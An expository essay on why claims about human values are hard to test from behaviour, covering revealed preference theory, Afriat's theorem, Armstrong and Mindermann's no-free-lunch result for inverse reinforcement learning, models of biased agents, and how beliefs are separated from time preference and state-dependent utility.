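# Hard-to-test claims about the structure of human values, and how to reason about them

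## What a claim about the structure of someone's values says

Economists, psychologists, philosophers and ordinary people all make claims about the structure of human values. Such a claim describes which goods people would give up for which others, how fast value rises as there is more of a good thing, or what people want for itself and what only as a means. For example, "no amount of music would make up for losing a friend" is a claim about structure, while "most people like music" only reports something people like. Claims about structure are hard to test because nobody can observe values directly. The evidence consists of what people do, what they say, and guesses about what they would want if they thought for longer, and it often fits a claim and its denial about equally well.

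Stafford's *The Surprising Deceptions of Individual Choice* describes a listener who insists that she loves highbrow music and talks at length about composers and concertos. Her Spotify account lists Taylor Swift as her most played artist, with 847 hours in the last year, or a little over two hours a day. Suppose two of her friends argue over which kind of music she really prefers. One thinks she prefers pop and talks about concertos to impress people. The other thinks she prefers concertos but plays pop while she works because concertos take more attention than she can spare. Both friends accept the log and have heard her talk about composers, but they disagree about what the log and the talk are evidence of.

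### Preference, utility and three kinds of evidence

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether or not it ever shows in a choice. A utility function represents the person's preferences by assigning higher numbers to the outcomes she ranks higher. If she ranks concertos above pop and pop above silence, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, which only record her ranking. Hausman (2023) stresses in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that utility in this sense is not a special good that people seek or accumulate.

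Ordinal information gives only the order of the options, so 300, 2 and 1 would serve as well as 3, 2 and 1 for concertos, pop and silence. Cardinal information also gives the relative sizes of the differences, so the two sets of numbers are no longer interchangeable. With 3, 2 and 1, the step from pop to concertos is worth as much as the step from silence to pop, but with 300, 2 and 1 it is worth 298 times as much. The zero point and the unit of a cardinal scale are still arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Some claims about structure need only an order ("she would never trade a friend for music, however much music"). Others, such as claims about how fast value rises, need cardinal information.

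Evidence about preferences comes in three kinds:

- A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what someone chooses, such as the 847 hours.
- A stated preference is one that an observer infers from what someone says she wants or would choose.
- A reflective preference is what someone would want after more information and thought. Here the evidence is a prediction, and it means little until somebody specifies the conditions. The listener after a month of attentive listening and the listener after a month with nobody to impress may not want the same thing.

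Economists tend to trust the first kind most, because people can say they value something without acting on it. Stafford's example is a diner who says he would pay more for healthy food but orders the cheap burger at every meal. Choices also need interpreting, though. *Private and Public Preferences* (1990) takes the case of someone who joins a riot against the government. We can infer only the truism that he preferred rioting to not rioting, and not that he wants a new government, since he may have joined only because he thought it was dangerous to stay out.

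### What choices alone can test

Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists work from choices, without assuming a utility function in advance. Sydney Afriat and Hal Varian later turned the idea into a test that can be run on a record of purchases. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the work that followed. It begins by noting that there is nothing to test without a further assumption, because any record of purchases could come from a shopper who is indifferent between all baskets of goods.

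The usual remedy is to assume that the shopper is never satisfied, so some small change would improve any basket. In practice this mostly means that she would rather have more than less. If she buys basket A when basket B costs no more, economists say that A is revealed preferred to B. If B costs less, the preference is strict, because she could have bought B and used the leftover money to improve it.

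The consistency condition, which economists call the generalized axiom of revealed preference, rules out any chain of purchases in which each basket is revealed preferred to the next and the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. Two purchases are enough to violate it. Let basket A hold four apples and one loaf, and basket B one apple and four loaves.

| | Apple | Loaf | Cost of A | Cost of B | She buys |
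|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $2 | $1 | $9 | $6 | A |
| Week 2 | $1 | $2 | $6 | $9 | B |

In week 1 she spent $9 on A when she could have bought B for $6 and three more loaves with the change, so A must rank strictly above B. In week 2 the same reasoning puts B strictly above A, so no single ranking fits both weeks. The purchases alone don't show why. Her tastes may have changed between the weeks, or she may have misread a price tag or had a guest to feed in week 2.

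Going the other way is less obvious. Afriat proved in 1967 that the condition is all that utility maximization implies here: whenever a record meets it, some well-behaved utility function fits the record. The proof runs through a set of inequalities that a computer can check. Give each purchase t a utility number u(t) and a positive number λ(t), which one can read as how much an extra dollar was worth to the shopper at the time. The record passes if such numbers exist with

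u(s) ≤ u(t) + λ(t) × (cost of basket s at the prices of t − cost of basket t at the prices of t)

for every pair of purchases s and t. In the table the bracket is −$3 both times, so the inequalities are u(B) ≤ u(A) − 3λ(1) and u(A) ≤ u(B) − 3λ(2). Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ(1) + λ(2)), which is impossible when both λ's are positive.

If she instead buys the cheaper basket each week, B in week 1 and A in week 2, she spends $6 each time, the other basket costs $9, and the bracket becomes +$3. With both λ's at 1, the inequalities hold if u(A) = u(B), if u(A) = 2 and u(B) = 1, or if u(A) = 1 and u(B) = 2. Her record passes the test but doesn't show which basket she would take if someone offered her either one free. Encyclopedia.pub's *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* makes the general point that a finite set of consistent choices may not determine the ordering.

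### The same purchases at every price

More purchases could close that gap. If she later buys A when B costs less, and her tastes haven't changed, we can conclude that she ranks A above B. A second gap would remain however many purchases we observed.

A utility function fits a shopper's record if, at each purchase, the basket she chose scores at least as high as every other basket she could afford. Only the order of the scores matters, so any rescaling that keeps the order fits equally well. For example, her choices might fit a function that multiplies the number of apples by the number of loaves. With one apple in the basket, one, two and three loaves score 1, 2 and 3, so each loaf adds the same amount. Taking the square root of every score gives 1, 1.41 and 1.73, so each loaf adds less than the one before. Squaring the scores instead gives 1, 4 and 9, so each loaf adds more. All three functions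 rank the baskets the same way and lead to the same purchases at every price. Her receipts, however many there are, therefore can't settle whether an extra loaf matters less to her the more loaves she has.

Afriat's theorem also implies that purchases can never count against the claim that "each extra unit adds no more than the last". Dziewulski and colleagues note that any record of purchases that fits a shopper who always wants more also fits one with a concave utility function, which is roughly the mathematical form of that claim.

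Choices between gambles can distinguish the three functions if we assume that the shopper ranks gambles by their average utility, as in the standard theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose she can have one apple and two loaves for certain, or a coin toss between one apple with one loaf and one apple with three loaves. If her utility is the product, the coin toss averages 2, the same as the sure basket, and she is indifferent. If it is the square root of the product, the toss averages about 1.37 against 1.41, and she takes the sure basket. If it is the square, the toss averages 5 against 4, and she gambles. Her choice gives cardinal information only under the assumption about averages, because a shopper who values every loaf equally but dislikes not knowing what she will get would also take the sure basket.

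### Is a preference a pattern of choice or a state of mind?

Philosophers disagree about what "preference" means. Some take a preference to be a pattern of choice. On this reading, "she prefers A to B" means that she chooses A over B, or would if she faced both. The reading is common in economics, and Thoma (2021) defends it in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. Others take a preference to be a mental state that explains the choice. In Hausman's version, it is a total comparative evaluation, which ranks the alternatives as the person understands them, in light of everything she takes to matter for the choice. The ranking need not be wise or well informed, and parts of it may rest on whim.

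Thoma's case for the choice-based reading starts from the variety of motives. People choose from habit, on impulse, out of obligation or after long deliberation, and researchers have fitted the same models to rats and pigeons. A theory of consistent choice covers all these cases without assuming anything about the mental process behind them. She also argues that the preferences in economic models can't be ordinary mental states. In her example, a flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, with both available on both days. If the options are just "coffee" and "tea", her choices are inconsistent unless she is indifferent, and the flatmate knows she isn't, because on either day she would have gone to slightly more trouble for the same drink. He can make her choices consistent by describing the options more finely, as coffee on an ordinary morning and tea before an important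 meeting, with further detail about the quality of the tea and how much is left. But he explains what she did by citing much coarser wants, namely that she likes the taste of coffee and that she wanted to stay calm for the meeting. Thoma holds that these coarse wants explain her choices, and that the fine-grained "preferences" in the model are best read as a summary of those choices.

Hausman calls the choice-based reading untenable, and his best examples are preferences about things the person doesn't get to choose. A voter prefers that one candidate win, and a player in a game cares which outcome the other player will pick. If preferences were only choices, neither would have these preferences, yet they explain the vote and the move. A defender could reply that preferences are what people would choose if they could. Hausman answers that a hypothetical choice is a prediction, not a choice,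 and that it assumes the person has a present disposition to choose in a certain way if she came to believe the options were open to her. He counts that disposition as already a mental state.

People with opposite preferences can also behave the same way because their beliefs differ. In an example Hausman takes from Francesco Guala, Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts what she calls a limited mentalism: an economist must describe the options as the agent sees them, so Vesuvio was never among Tony's options. She holds that preference itself can still be understood in terms of choice. Hausman replies that Tony and Vincent then no longer made the same choice, and that an onlooker could not tell from their behaviour what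 either of them was choosing between. That seems right, and it is a problem for anyone who hoped to infer preferences from behaviour without first making assumptions about what people believe. It is a weaker objection to Thoma's main claim, because she already accepts that beliefs matter.

Critics also object that a pattern of choice cannot explain the choices that make it up. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, answers that this is too narrow a view of explanation, because showing that many choices fit one pattern is a way of explaining them. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds it surprising that the theory has survived so much criticism, and argues against the philosophers who have revived it.

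Treating preference as a black box raises a more direct worry for anyone who wants to know what people value, rather than what they will buy, because it can hide conflicts between a person's desires. Sotala (2016) makes this point in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, a paper on how an AI system might learn what people value, while granting that the approach has served economics well. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. In a task that psychologists use with small children, a child points at one of two trays, one with five treats and one with two, and receives the treats on the tray they didn't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five and get the two, although they understand the rule. Judged only by their choices, they prefer fewer treats. Describing the options as the child sees them does not help, because the child has no false belief to correct. The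 researchers did not report how the children felt about it, but Sotala presumes, reasonably, that they were not happy.

The two answers also differ over what an "unobservable" value would be. If a preference is a pattern of choice, an unobserved preference is a choice that the person has not yet faced. When two descriptions of her agree about every choice she would make in any circumstances, no further fact could make one right and the other wrong. If a preference is a mental state, there may well be such a fact. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) give preferences the same status as electrons and electromagnetic fields, which physicists take to be real although nobody sees them. On that view, one of the listener's two friends may be right even if nothing she ever says or does settles which.

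Thoma's version of the choice-based answer leaves the hard questions open. She agrees that people have coarse wants, such as a liking for the taste of coffee, and that explaining what they do means inferring those wants from the pattern of their choices. A claim like "people want nothing except pleasant experience" is about these coarse wants, so the listener's friends can continue their argument however the dispute over the word "preference" is settled.

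### When the evidence cannot decide

Underdetermination is the situation in which two or more hypotheses about someone's values fit all the available evidence equally well. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let H₁ be the hypothesis that the listener prefers pop, H₂ the hypothesis that she prefers concertos and works to pop, and E the listening log. Then

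P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

The left side is the ratio of the posteriors, the probabilities of the two hypotheses once the log is known. The last bracket is the ratio of the priors, their probabilities beforehand. If both hypotheses make the log equally probable, the middle bracket equals 1 and the two ratios are the same. A friend who began at three to one for pop and another who began at three to one for concertos both keep their original odds, even after another year of the same log. Both hypotheses can still gain on a third, such as that she dislikes music altogether. They might rise from 30% and 10% to 60% and 20%, which is still three to one.

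The friends' evidence so far leaves their question about the listener open, but a different observation might help. Suppose H₁ gives an 80% chance that she will put on pop when she is alone on a free evening with nothing else to do, and H₂ gives 20%. If she does put on pop, the middle bracket is 4, and the friend who put the odds at three to one for concertos should now put them at four to three for pop. No purchase could help in the shopper's case, because the product, its square and its square root all give the same probability to every purchase she could make.

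People who still want an answer have two options. They can add an identifying assumption, a premise that the data cannot confirm but that lets them pick out one hypothesis, such as that what people play when alone is what they like best. Or they can make only weak assumptions and accept bounds, the range of answers that remain possible, which economists call partial identification. Blundell (2005), in *How Revealing is Revealed Preference?*, reports that revealed preference methods yield tight bounds on how demand responds to prices and on the welfare cost to consumers of price and tax changes. Those welfare bounds still depend on the premise that shoppers buy what they want, and once an observer allows for mistakes of any kind, any goal fits any behaviour.

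## Does an odd choice show an odd value or a mistake?

Rosa and Paul have a friend who smokes a pack a day and tells them he wants to stop. Rosa believes him, and thinks he keeps giving in to the craving. Paul thinks their friend likes smoking enough to accept the risks, and talks about stopping because people expect that of smokers.

Rosa claims that the smoker wants something and pursues it badly, and people say the same about dieters and about students who start an essay the night before. The claim involves two unknowns, what the smoker wants and how well he acts on it. His friends see only his actions, which depend on both, so a different view of his wants can always fit those actions if they also change their view of how he pursues them.

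### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem for inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what someone wants from a record of what they do. They model a person in two parts. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and covers everything between wanting and doing, such as skill, bias and forgetfulness. The result is a policy π, which lists what the person would do in each situation they could face. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those wants and that planner would behave exactly as the person does.

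Armstrong and Mindermann help the observer by assuming that she knows a person's whole policy. She can already predict everything he would do, so watching him for longer would teach her nothing. The policy also includes what he says, and he might say "I want to stop" out of honesty or politeness.

Their Theorem 1 has two halves:

- For every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy.
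- Any planner that can produce the policy at all produces it from some reward function.

The first half is true because a planner could ignore the reward function and always return π. The second half is true by definition. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, and it rules out only planners that could never have produced it.

The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. To update on the smoking, Rosa needs the probability that he would smoke if he wanted to quit. That is

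P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p),

where the sum runs over all planners. She can't compute it until she says how probable each planner is, and the smoking doesn't tell her that.

### Five accounts of a man with two buttons

Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives a small example of how different the accounts compatible with the same behavior can be. Suppose a man sits in front of button 0 and button 1, while an outsider holds a third button, X. The man starts by pressing button 0 every turn, and he switches to the other button each time the outsider presses X. He stops after a fixed number of turns. Here are five accounts of him, all of which predict every press correctly.

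| What he wants | How he pursues it | How to help him |
|---|---|---|
| To press whichever button he is about to press | Perfectly | Leave him alone |
| To avoid whichever button he is about to press | Perfectly badly | Make him press the other one |
| Nothing | He would press the same buttons whatever he wanted | Nothing helps or harms him |
| To press button 0 | Well, until X overrides him | Keep the outsider away from X |
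| To press button 1 | Badly, until X frees him | Press X once |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the accounts in the top three rows degenerate. The perfectly rational account assigns a reward of 1 to whatever he does under the policy and 0 to everything else, and its planner picks the action with the highest reward. The perfectly anti-rational account assigns −1 instead of 1, and its planner picks the action with the lowest reward. The indifferent account sets every reward to 0 and uses the planner from the proof of Theorem 1.

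The other two rows are closer to how people talk about each other. Armstrong suggests thinking of X as coercive brain surgery if the man wants button 0, and as a release from annoying social obligations if he wants button 1. The same presses also fit a third story, in which X changes which button gives him pleasure and he is rational throughout.

One reader of the essay asked why the answer isn't simply that the framework doesn't apply. The reader gave the example of a pen, which leaves marks on paper until somebody presses its button and the tip retracts. Nobody asks what the pen wants. That seems a fair complaint about the essay's example, since something so simple needn't want anything. Armstrong replied that many human values, especially ones people haven't examined much, also shift with considerations that may or may not be relevant. The complaint doesn't help with the smoker, because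 Rosa and Paul agree that he wants something.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

The degenerate accounts look contrived, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simpler accounts, the way scientists usually deal with contrived theories, doesn't rule them out. They measure an account's complexity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

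One short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", produces the policy from any compatible planner and reward function, including the true ones. Another short instruction turns the policy into any of the degenerate accounts. For the rational one, it would be something like "reward whatever the policy does, then pick the highest reward". These extra instructions have a small combined length c, so no degenerate account is more than c longer than the true account, however simple the true account is.

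Reversing an account is even simpler. It takes a minus sign in front of the reward function and a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour stays the same. If Rosa is right that the smoker values his health, enjoys cigarettes and gives in too easily, then a program of nearly the same length describes a man who hates both health and the pleasure of smoking but chooses as though he loved them.

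Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account of a person would be longer than the degenerate ones, because it would have to state the exact size of each bias. For instance, experimenters have found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a shopper would have to include the size of the effect for each product. They offer this part as a conjecture, and it is open to doubt. If a person's behaviour comes from his wants and his biases, the shortest program that predicts the behaviour may have to contain both, and then the degenerate accounts would be no shorter than the true one. But even then, simplicity would give no reason to prefer the true account, and the argument from reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture.

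It is less clear how much the extra length matters. The usual way to turn simplicity into a prior probability is to halve the probability for each extra bit of program. If the minus signs add ten bits, the account without them starts out about a thousand times more probable. Observing behaviour doesn't change that ratio, because both accounts predict the same behaviour. A large enough constant difference in length could therefore be enough to choose between the accounts, provided it favoured the right one.

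Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their claim, that simplicity doesn't single out the sensible account of a person, depends on the programming language. It would be false in a language designed so that the sensible account is the one-character program "0" and every other account is enormously long. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed length, but that length can be as large as you like. They therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign have short programs, and they grant that nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. In NeurIPS's reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), one reviewer of an earlier draft complained that the constant in its theorems could be large and asked for an upper limit on it, but expected the central claim to hold anyway. I think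 that's right for ordinary programming languages, where a minus sign adds little length. Someone who picks a special language because it makes the sensible account short has in effect made an identifying assumption about people.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the indifferent account about as simple as before. Another proposal requires the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which excludes all three degenerate accounts. But an observer could still meet that requirement by dividing the situations into two groups and calling the man indifferent in one and perfectly rational in the other.

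### Why it matters which account is true

Scientists often live with theories that no evidence can tell apart. As a comparison, Armstrong imagines in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour general relativity over the angel theory, but this is harmless in practice because an engineer who believed in the angels would build the same satellites.

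Two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behaviour but imply opposite ways of helping that person. A good friend would bring the smoker cigarettes if Paul is right, but hide them if Rosa is. A reader of Armstrong's essay gives a more disturbing case. Most people never try heroin, but many of them would act as though they wanted more if they did. This behaviour fits the conclusion that they want heroin and are making a mistake by not taking it, though nearly everyone rejects that conclusion.

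Another reader pointed out that the angels would matter to someone who cared about angels. This makes the contrast with physics a little less sharp than Armstrong suggests. Identical predictions are harmless only if nobody cares about what the theories differ on, and people do care about what their friends want.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a helper could do. Regret is the gap between the best result the person could have had and the result the helper gets for him, both judged by his true reward function. If the helper assumes nothing about the planner, then whatever she does, there is some reward function on which her regret is at least half of the largest regret possible. Suppose she must press one of two buttons for him, and he values one at 1 and the other at −1, but she doesn't know which. If she picks the wrong one, her regret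 is 2, the maximum. If she tosses a coin, her expected regret is 1 whichever he prefers, and no other method has a better worst case. In practice, though, every helper assumes something about the planner.

### Shared judgments and the principle of charity

People often agree when they judge each other's mistakes. If a man walks to a café that closed an hour ago, observers assume he thought it was open, not that he wanted to visit a closed café. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people who agree must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, which are identifying assumptions in the sense used above. In a 2020 talk, Armstrong gave the example of a programmer who writes a clickbait filter, finds that it removes a good article, and "fixes the bug". The programmer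 has put his own values into the filter, and users are happy with it because they mostly share them.

This reply explains how people reach their verdicts, but their agreement doesn't make the verdicts true unless the assumptions they share are true. People also don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller, who found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who asked people in 1974 about a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one side.

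Philosophers have tried to write the shared assumptions down. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson and David Lewis both asked how someone could interpret a stranger from scratch, and both relied on the principle of charity. Davidson's interpreter assumes that the stranger's beliefs are mostly true and fit together, by the interpreter's own standards. Lewis's interpreter should credit the stranger with the beliefs, and also the desires, that he ought to have given the life he has led. Lewis separately requires that these give the stranger good reasons for what he does.

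The principle of charity rules out the degenerate accounts. If the man with the buttons is indifferent, he has no reasons for anything he does, and if he is anti-rational, he has reasons to do the opposite. The perfectly rational account gives the man reasons, but his desires are bizarre, because he would have to want to press button 0 when the count of X is even and button 1 when it is odd, for no further purpose.

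It helps much less in choosing between Rosa's and Paul's accounts, because both describe an intelligible person. Lewis's two requirements even support different accounts. If the smoker must have good reasons, then he probably thinks that what he gets out of smoking is worth the risk, as Paul says. If he must have the desires that people ought to have, then he wants to be healthy, and Rosa's account looks better. The same conflict comes up with almost any odd choice. We'll find more odd values if we assume people are more rational, and more mistakes if we assume their values are more ordinary. An observer who relies heavily on assuming ordinary desires will also miss the people whose values really are unusual.

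Even charitable assumptions about an agent's beliefs can leave its behaviour uncertain. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study an AI system under very generous assumptions: it chooses the best action by its own model of the world, and it is right about what its actions do in the setting where people have observed it. In one example, the system picks treatments for patients, and an observer tries to predict what it would pick for patients who also take a second drug that changes their blood pressure. The researchers construct two internal models that match every observation so far but lead to opposite treatments for the new patients. In other cases, the assumptions let an observer rule out some actions. The observer in the treatment example even knows what the system is trying to achieve, which Rosa and Paul don't know about the smoker.

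### Evidence from inside the head

Theorem 1 is about behaviour, which isn't the only possible evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice holds a full house, which beats anything Bob is likely to have, but he has played so confidently that he may have four tens. Alice calls. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win a big hand. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, so her call fits the first if she expects to win and the second if she expects to lose.

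Suppose we could read the procedure in Alice's head. She might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above half, or estimate it from Bob's manner and call if it is below half. Both procedures lead her to call, but only someone who wanted to lose would use the second.

This reply assumes that the observer can tell what the parts of the procedure stand for. A variable in a computer program may be named "chance of winning", but neurons have no labels. In the 2020 talk, Armstrong drew a diagram of an agent whose knowledge and preferences both feed into its choices, and asked the audience to imagine it with the labels erased. Because the two boxes occupy the same position in the diagram, an observer could swap them. Daniel Filan, who was in the audience, objected that a preference is more than anything in the head that affects decisions; for example, preferring something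 should make a person more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that we need a richer notion, and said that knowing more about the structure rules out a huge number of possibilities but still leaves too many. Steven Byrnes, in a question under one of Armstrong's posts, similarly guessed that even a perfect model of a brain would help only if we also had a rule for identifying beliefs and preferences in it.

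I think there is more hope here than the talk suggests, because the swap works on a diagram with a handful of boxes, and a real brain has far more structure for an interpretation to fit. If craving and planning depended on different brain processes, and only planning responded to new facts about lung cancer, that would be some evidence for Rosa's view. She would still need to assume that the part that responds to reasons represents his values better than the craving does, and Paul could deny that.

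### Fitting particular weaknesses

Another approach is to specify in advance which mistakes people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) begins with someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model that treats such lapses as random errors may predict the smoker's behavior well and still get their values wrong.

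Their model allows for false beliefs, noisy choices and one kind of inconsistency over time, which psychologists call hyperbolic discounting. A reward that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts for only $55. Thirty days in advance, the preference reverses, because $100 on day 30 counts for about $3.23 and $110 on day 31 for about $3.44. So the person plans to wait for the larger sum but takes the smaller one when day 30 comes.

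The paper applies this to people walking through a small town to lunch. One walker takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. If he made no random error, he must prefer the café, since he set out for it, but not by enough to resist donuts when they were close. A second walker foresees the problem and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. For the smoker, a similar sign might be leaving his wallet at home so he can't buy cigarettes.

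In one test, someone eats donuts on two days out of three and reaches the café once, by the longer route. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café, while a version without the inconsistency yields a preference for donuts. The researchers showed the same three days to 50 people, and 54% chose the café, with a reported margin of 7 points either way. This is good evidence that people don't just count choices, but poor evidence that they agree, because the margin includes an even split. The researchers also judged their model against human judgments, and they say that finding another standard is a priority.

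The method avoids Theorem 1 by excluding most planners. Its noise setting ranges from random to perfect choice, so it can't represent a person who seeks out what he likes least. If it also excludes the person's real weakness, it can go badly wrong. Steinhardt and Evans show this with a woman who has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last one. They fit a model in which she is rational apart from random noise. After six days of delay, the model gives a very high probability that the task is worth less to her than the effort. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never gives this a high probability. Comparing how well theories predict behavior may not reveal the error either. If someone does dull work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100, the theory that he enjoys dull work correctly predicts 99% of his days. A theory with the right goal could score lower if it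 got a few details wrong.

More recent work assumes other weaknesses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes people are rational except that attention takes effort. Its method tests whether a record of choices fits that description and, if so, again returns a set of possible answers, here utilities and levels of effort. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies yes-or-no decisions made under uncertainty. For example, a doctor who treats whenever the chance of disease is above 20% acts as though missing a case were four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. The paper gives conditions under which an observer can work out such a trade-off exactly, even from someone who doesn't decide optimally. Those conditions must limit the kinds of mistake the person can make,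 because Theorem 1 rules out an exact answer otherwise.

### Watching someone learn

The last reply is to look at how behaviour changes. In the comments on Armstrong's button essay, a reader imagines a small child choosing between a cupcake and a cricket. The first time, the child eats the cricket and cries. By the fiftieth time, the child reliably takes the cupcake and smiles. If we assume that people learn from experience, we can infer from the change that the child prefers the cupcake, without assuming that the early choices were rational.

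Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, examine what an observer can infer under such an assumption. In their setting, a person tries actions and experiences the rewards, while an observer sees only the actions. They first assume that the person's average shortfall, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do almost as well as the person by guessing that the latest action is the best one. But she can't learn how the other actions compare, because someone who always takes the same action has no shortfall whether that action is the only one rewarded or all actions are rewarded equally.

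An observer can learn more about a person's values by making a stronger assumption about how he chooses. Suppose he chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is his current estimate of the action's reward and β measures how closely his choices follow his estimates. Suppose also that his estimates approach the truth. In the long run, if he picks thrillers 80% of the time and comedies 20%, the difference in reward is log(4)/β. That is about 1.39 if β is 1 and 0.69 if β is 2, so the observer needs to know β. With β fixed, his less frequent choices help show how strongly he prefers one option to another, as well as which he prefers. The authors admit that the model doesn't capture the limits of real human reasoning.

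Both versions assume that practice brings people closer to what they want. This is plausible for somebody working out which films he likes, but Rosa denies that it is true of the smoker. His first cigarette probably made him cough, and twenty years later he lights one every morning without thinking. On this assumption, that history supports Paul. If the smoker quits at fifty and never goes back, the same assumption will support Rosa, although his wants may simply have changed by then.

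## Do people care less about the future, or doubt that it will come?

People's choices depend on both what they want and what they expect to happen, even when they make no mistakes. This makes it hard to test the common claim that people care less about a benefit simply because it comes later, a tendency economists call pure time preference. A student who spends her savings may care little about her life at sixty, or she may doubt that she will live that long.

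Suppose Nadia's employer offers her a bonus of $90 today or $100 in a year, and she finds the two equally good. Suppose also that an extra dollar will be as useful to her next year as it is now. She then gives next year's money a weight of 0.9, which is a product of two numbers:

0.9 = δ × q.

Here δ is how much she cares about a benefit next year compared with the same benefit today, and q is the probability she gives to collecting it. The employer might go bankrupt, for example. Her choice fits every row of this table:

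| δ | q | Value today of $100 next year, if she were sure to get it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | $100 |
| 0.95 | about 0.947 | $95 |
| 0.9 | 1 | $90 |

Since q can't be above 1, δ must be at least 0.9. If we assume that she doesn't care more about next year than about today, δ is between 0.9 and 1, so she could be fully patient. A more precise answer would help her employer decide whether to offer a bank guarantee, which would make the later bonus more attractive if she is patient but doubtful, but would do nothing if she is impatient and already sure of the money.

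Doubt can look like discounting over longer periods too. If Nadia thinks the offer has a 10% chance of falling through each year, she'll give a payment t years away a weight of 0.9ᵗ, even if she is fully patient. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that doubt can also produce the hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + kd) from the last section. A patient person gets exactly those weights if she doesn't know the daily risk and her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which makes small risks more likely than large ones. With k = 1, she would choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but when asked today she would also choose $110 on day 31 over $100 on day 30, which is the same reversal as before.

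She and an impatient person act differently when day 30 comes. If the offer is still good by then, she has learned that the risk is small. Her weight on one more day is now 31/32, so the $110 is worth about $107 to her and she waits as planned. A hyperbolic discounter gives in and takes the $100. So changing one's mind about a single offer as it gets closer is much better evidence of impatience than giving different answers about near and distant offers on the same day.

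### Beliefs and values in any uncertain choice

Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's choices under uncertainty meet certain conditions, we can describe her as maximizing expected utility, with one set of probabilities and one utility function (apart from its zero and unit). But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that a prize is worth the same to her whatever happens. Without that assumption, we can't use the theorem to separate what Nadia believes from what she wants.

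Suppose Nadia will be either healthy or ill next year, and she is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100 if she is healthy and one that pays $100 if she is ill. She might think the two outcomes are equally likely, or she might think that she will probably be healthy but that money would be four times as useful to her if she were ill.

| Account of Nadia | Next year | Probability | Utility of $100 | Product |
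|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even chances | Healthy | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| | Ill | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| Probably healthy | Healthy | 0.8 | 6.25 | 5 |
| | Ill | 0.2 | 25 | 5 |

To get from even chances to "probably healthy", we multiply every utility in the healthy state by 0.625 and every utility in the ill state by 2.5. Expected utility depends only on the products, so the two accounts agree about every bet on her health, for any prizes. The trick works for any probabilities P′ that give some chance to everything she thinks possible. If her original probabilities are P, we replace the utility u(s, x) of prize x in state s by

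u′(s, x) = u(s, x) × P(s) / P′(s).

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane make the point in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) with an example about currencies. In a simpler version, a dollar will buy either 100 or 200 yen next month, and someone is indifferent between winning 1,000 yen if it buys 100 and winning 1,000 yen if it buys 200. If a yen is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks them equally likely. But if a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think the second case twice as likely, because 1,000 yen is $10 in the first case and only $5 in the second.

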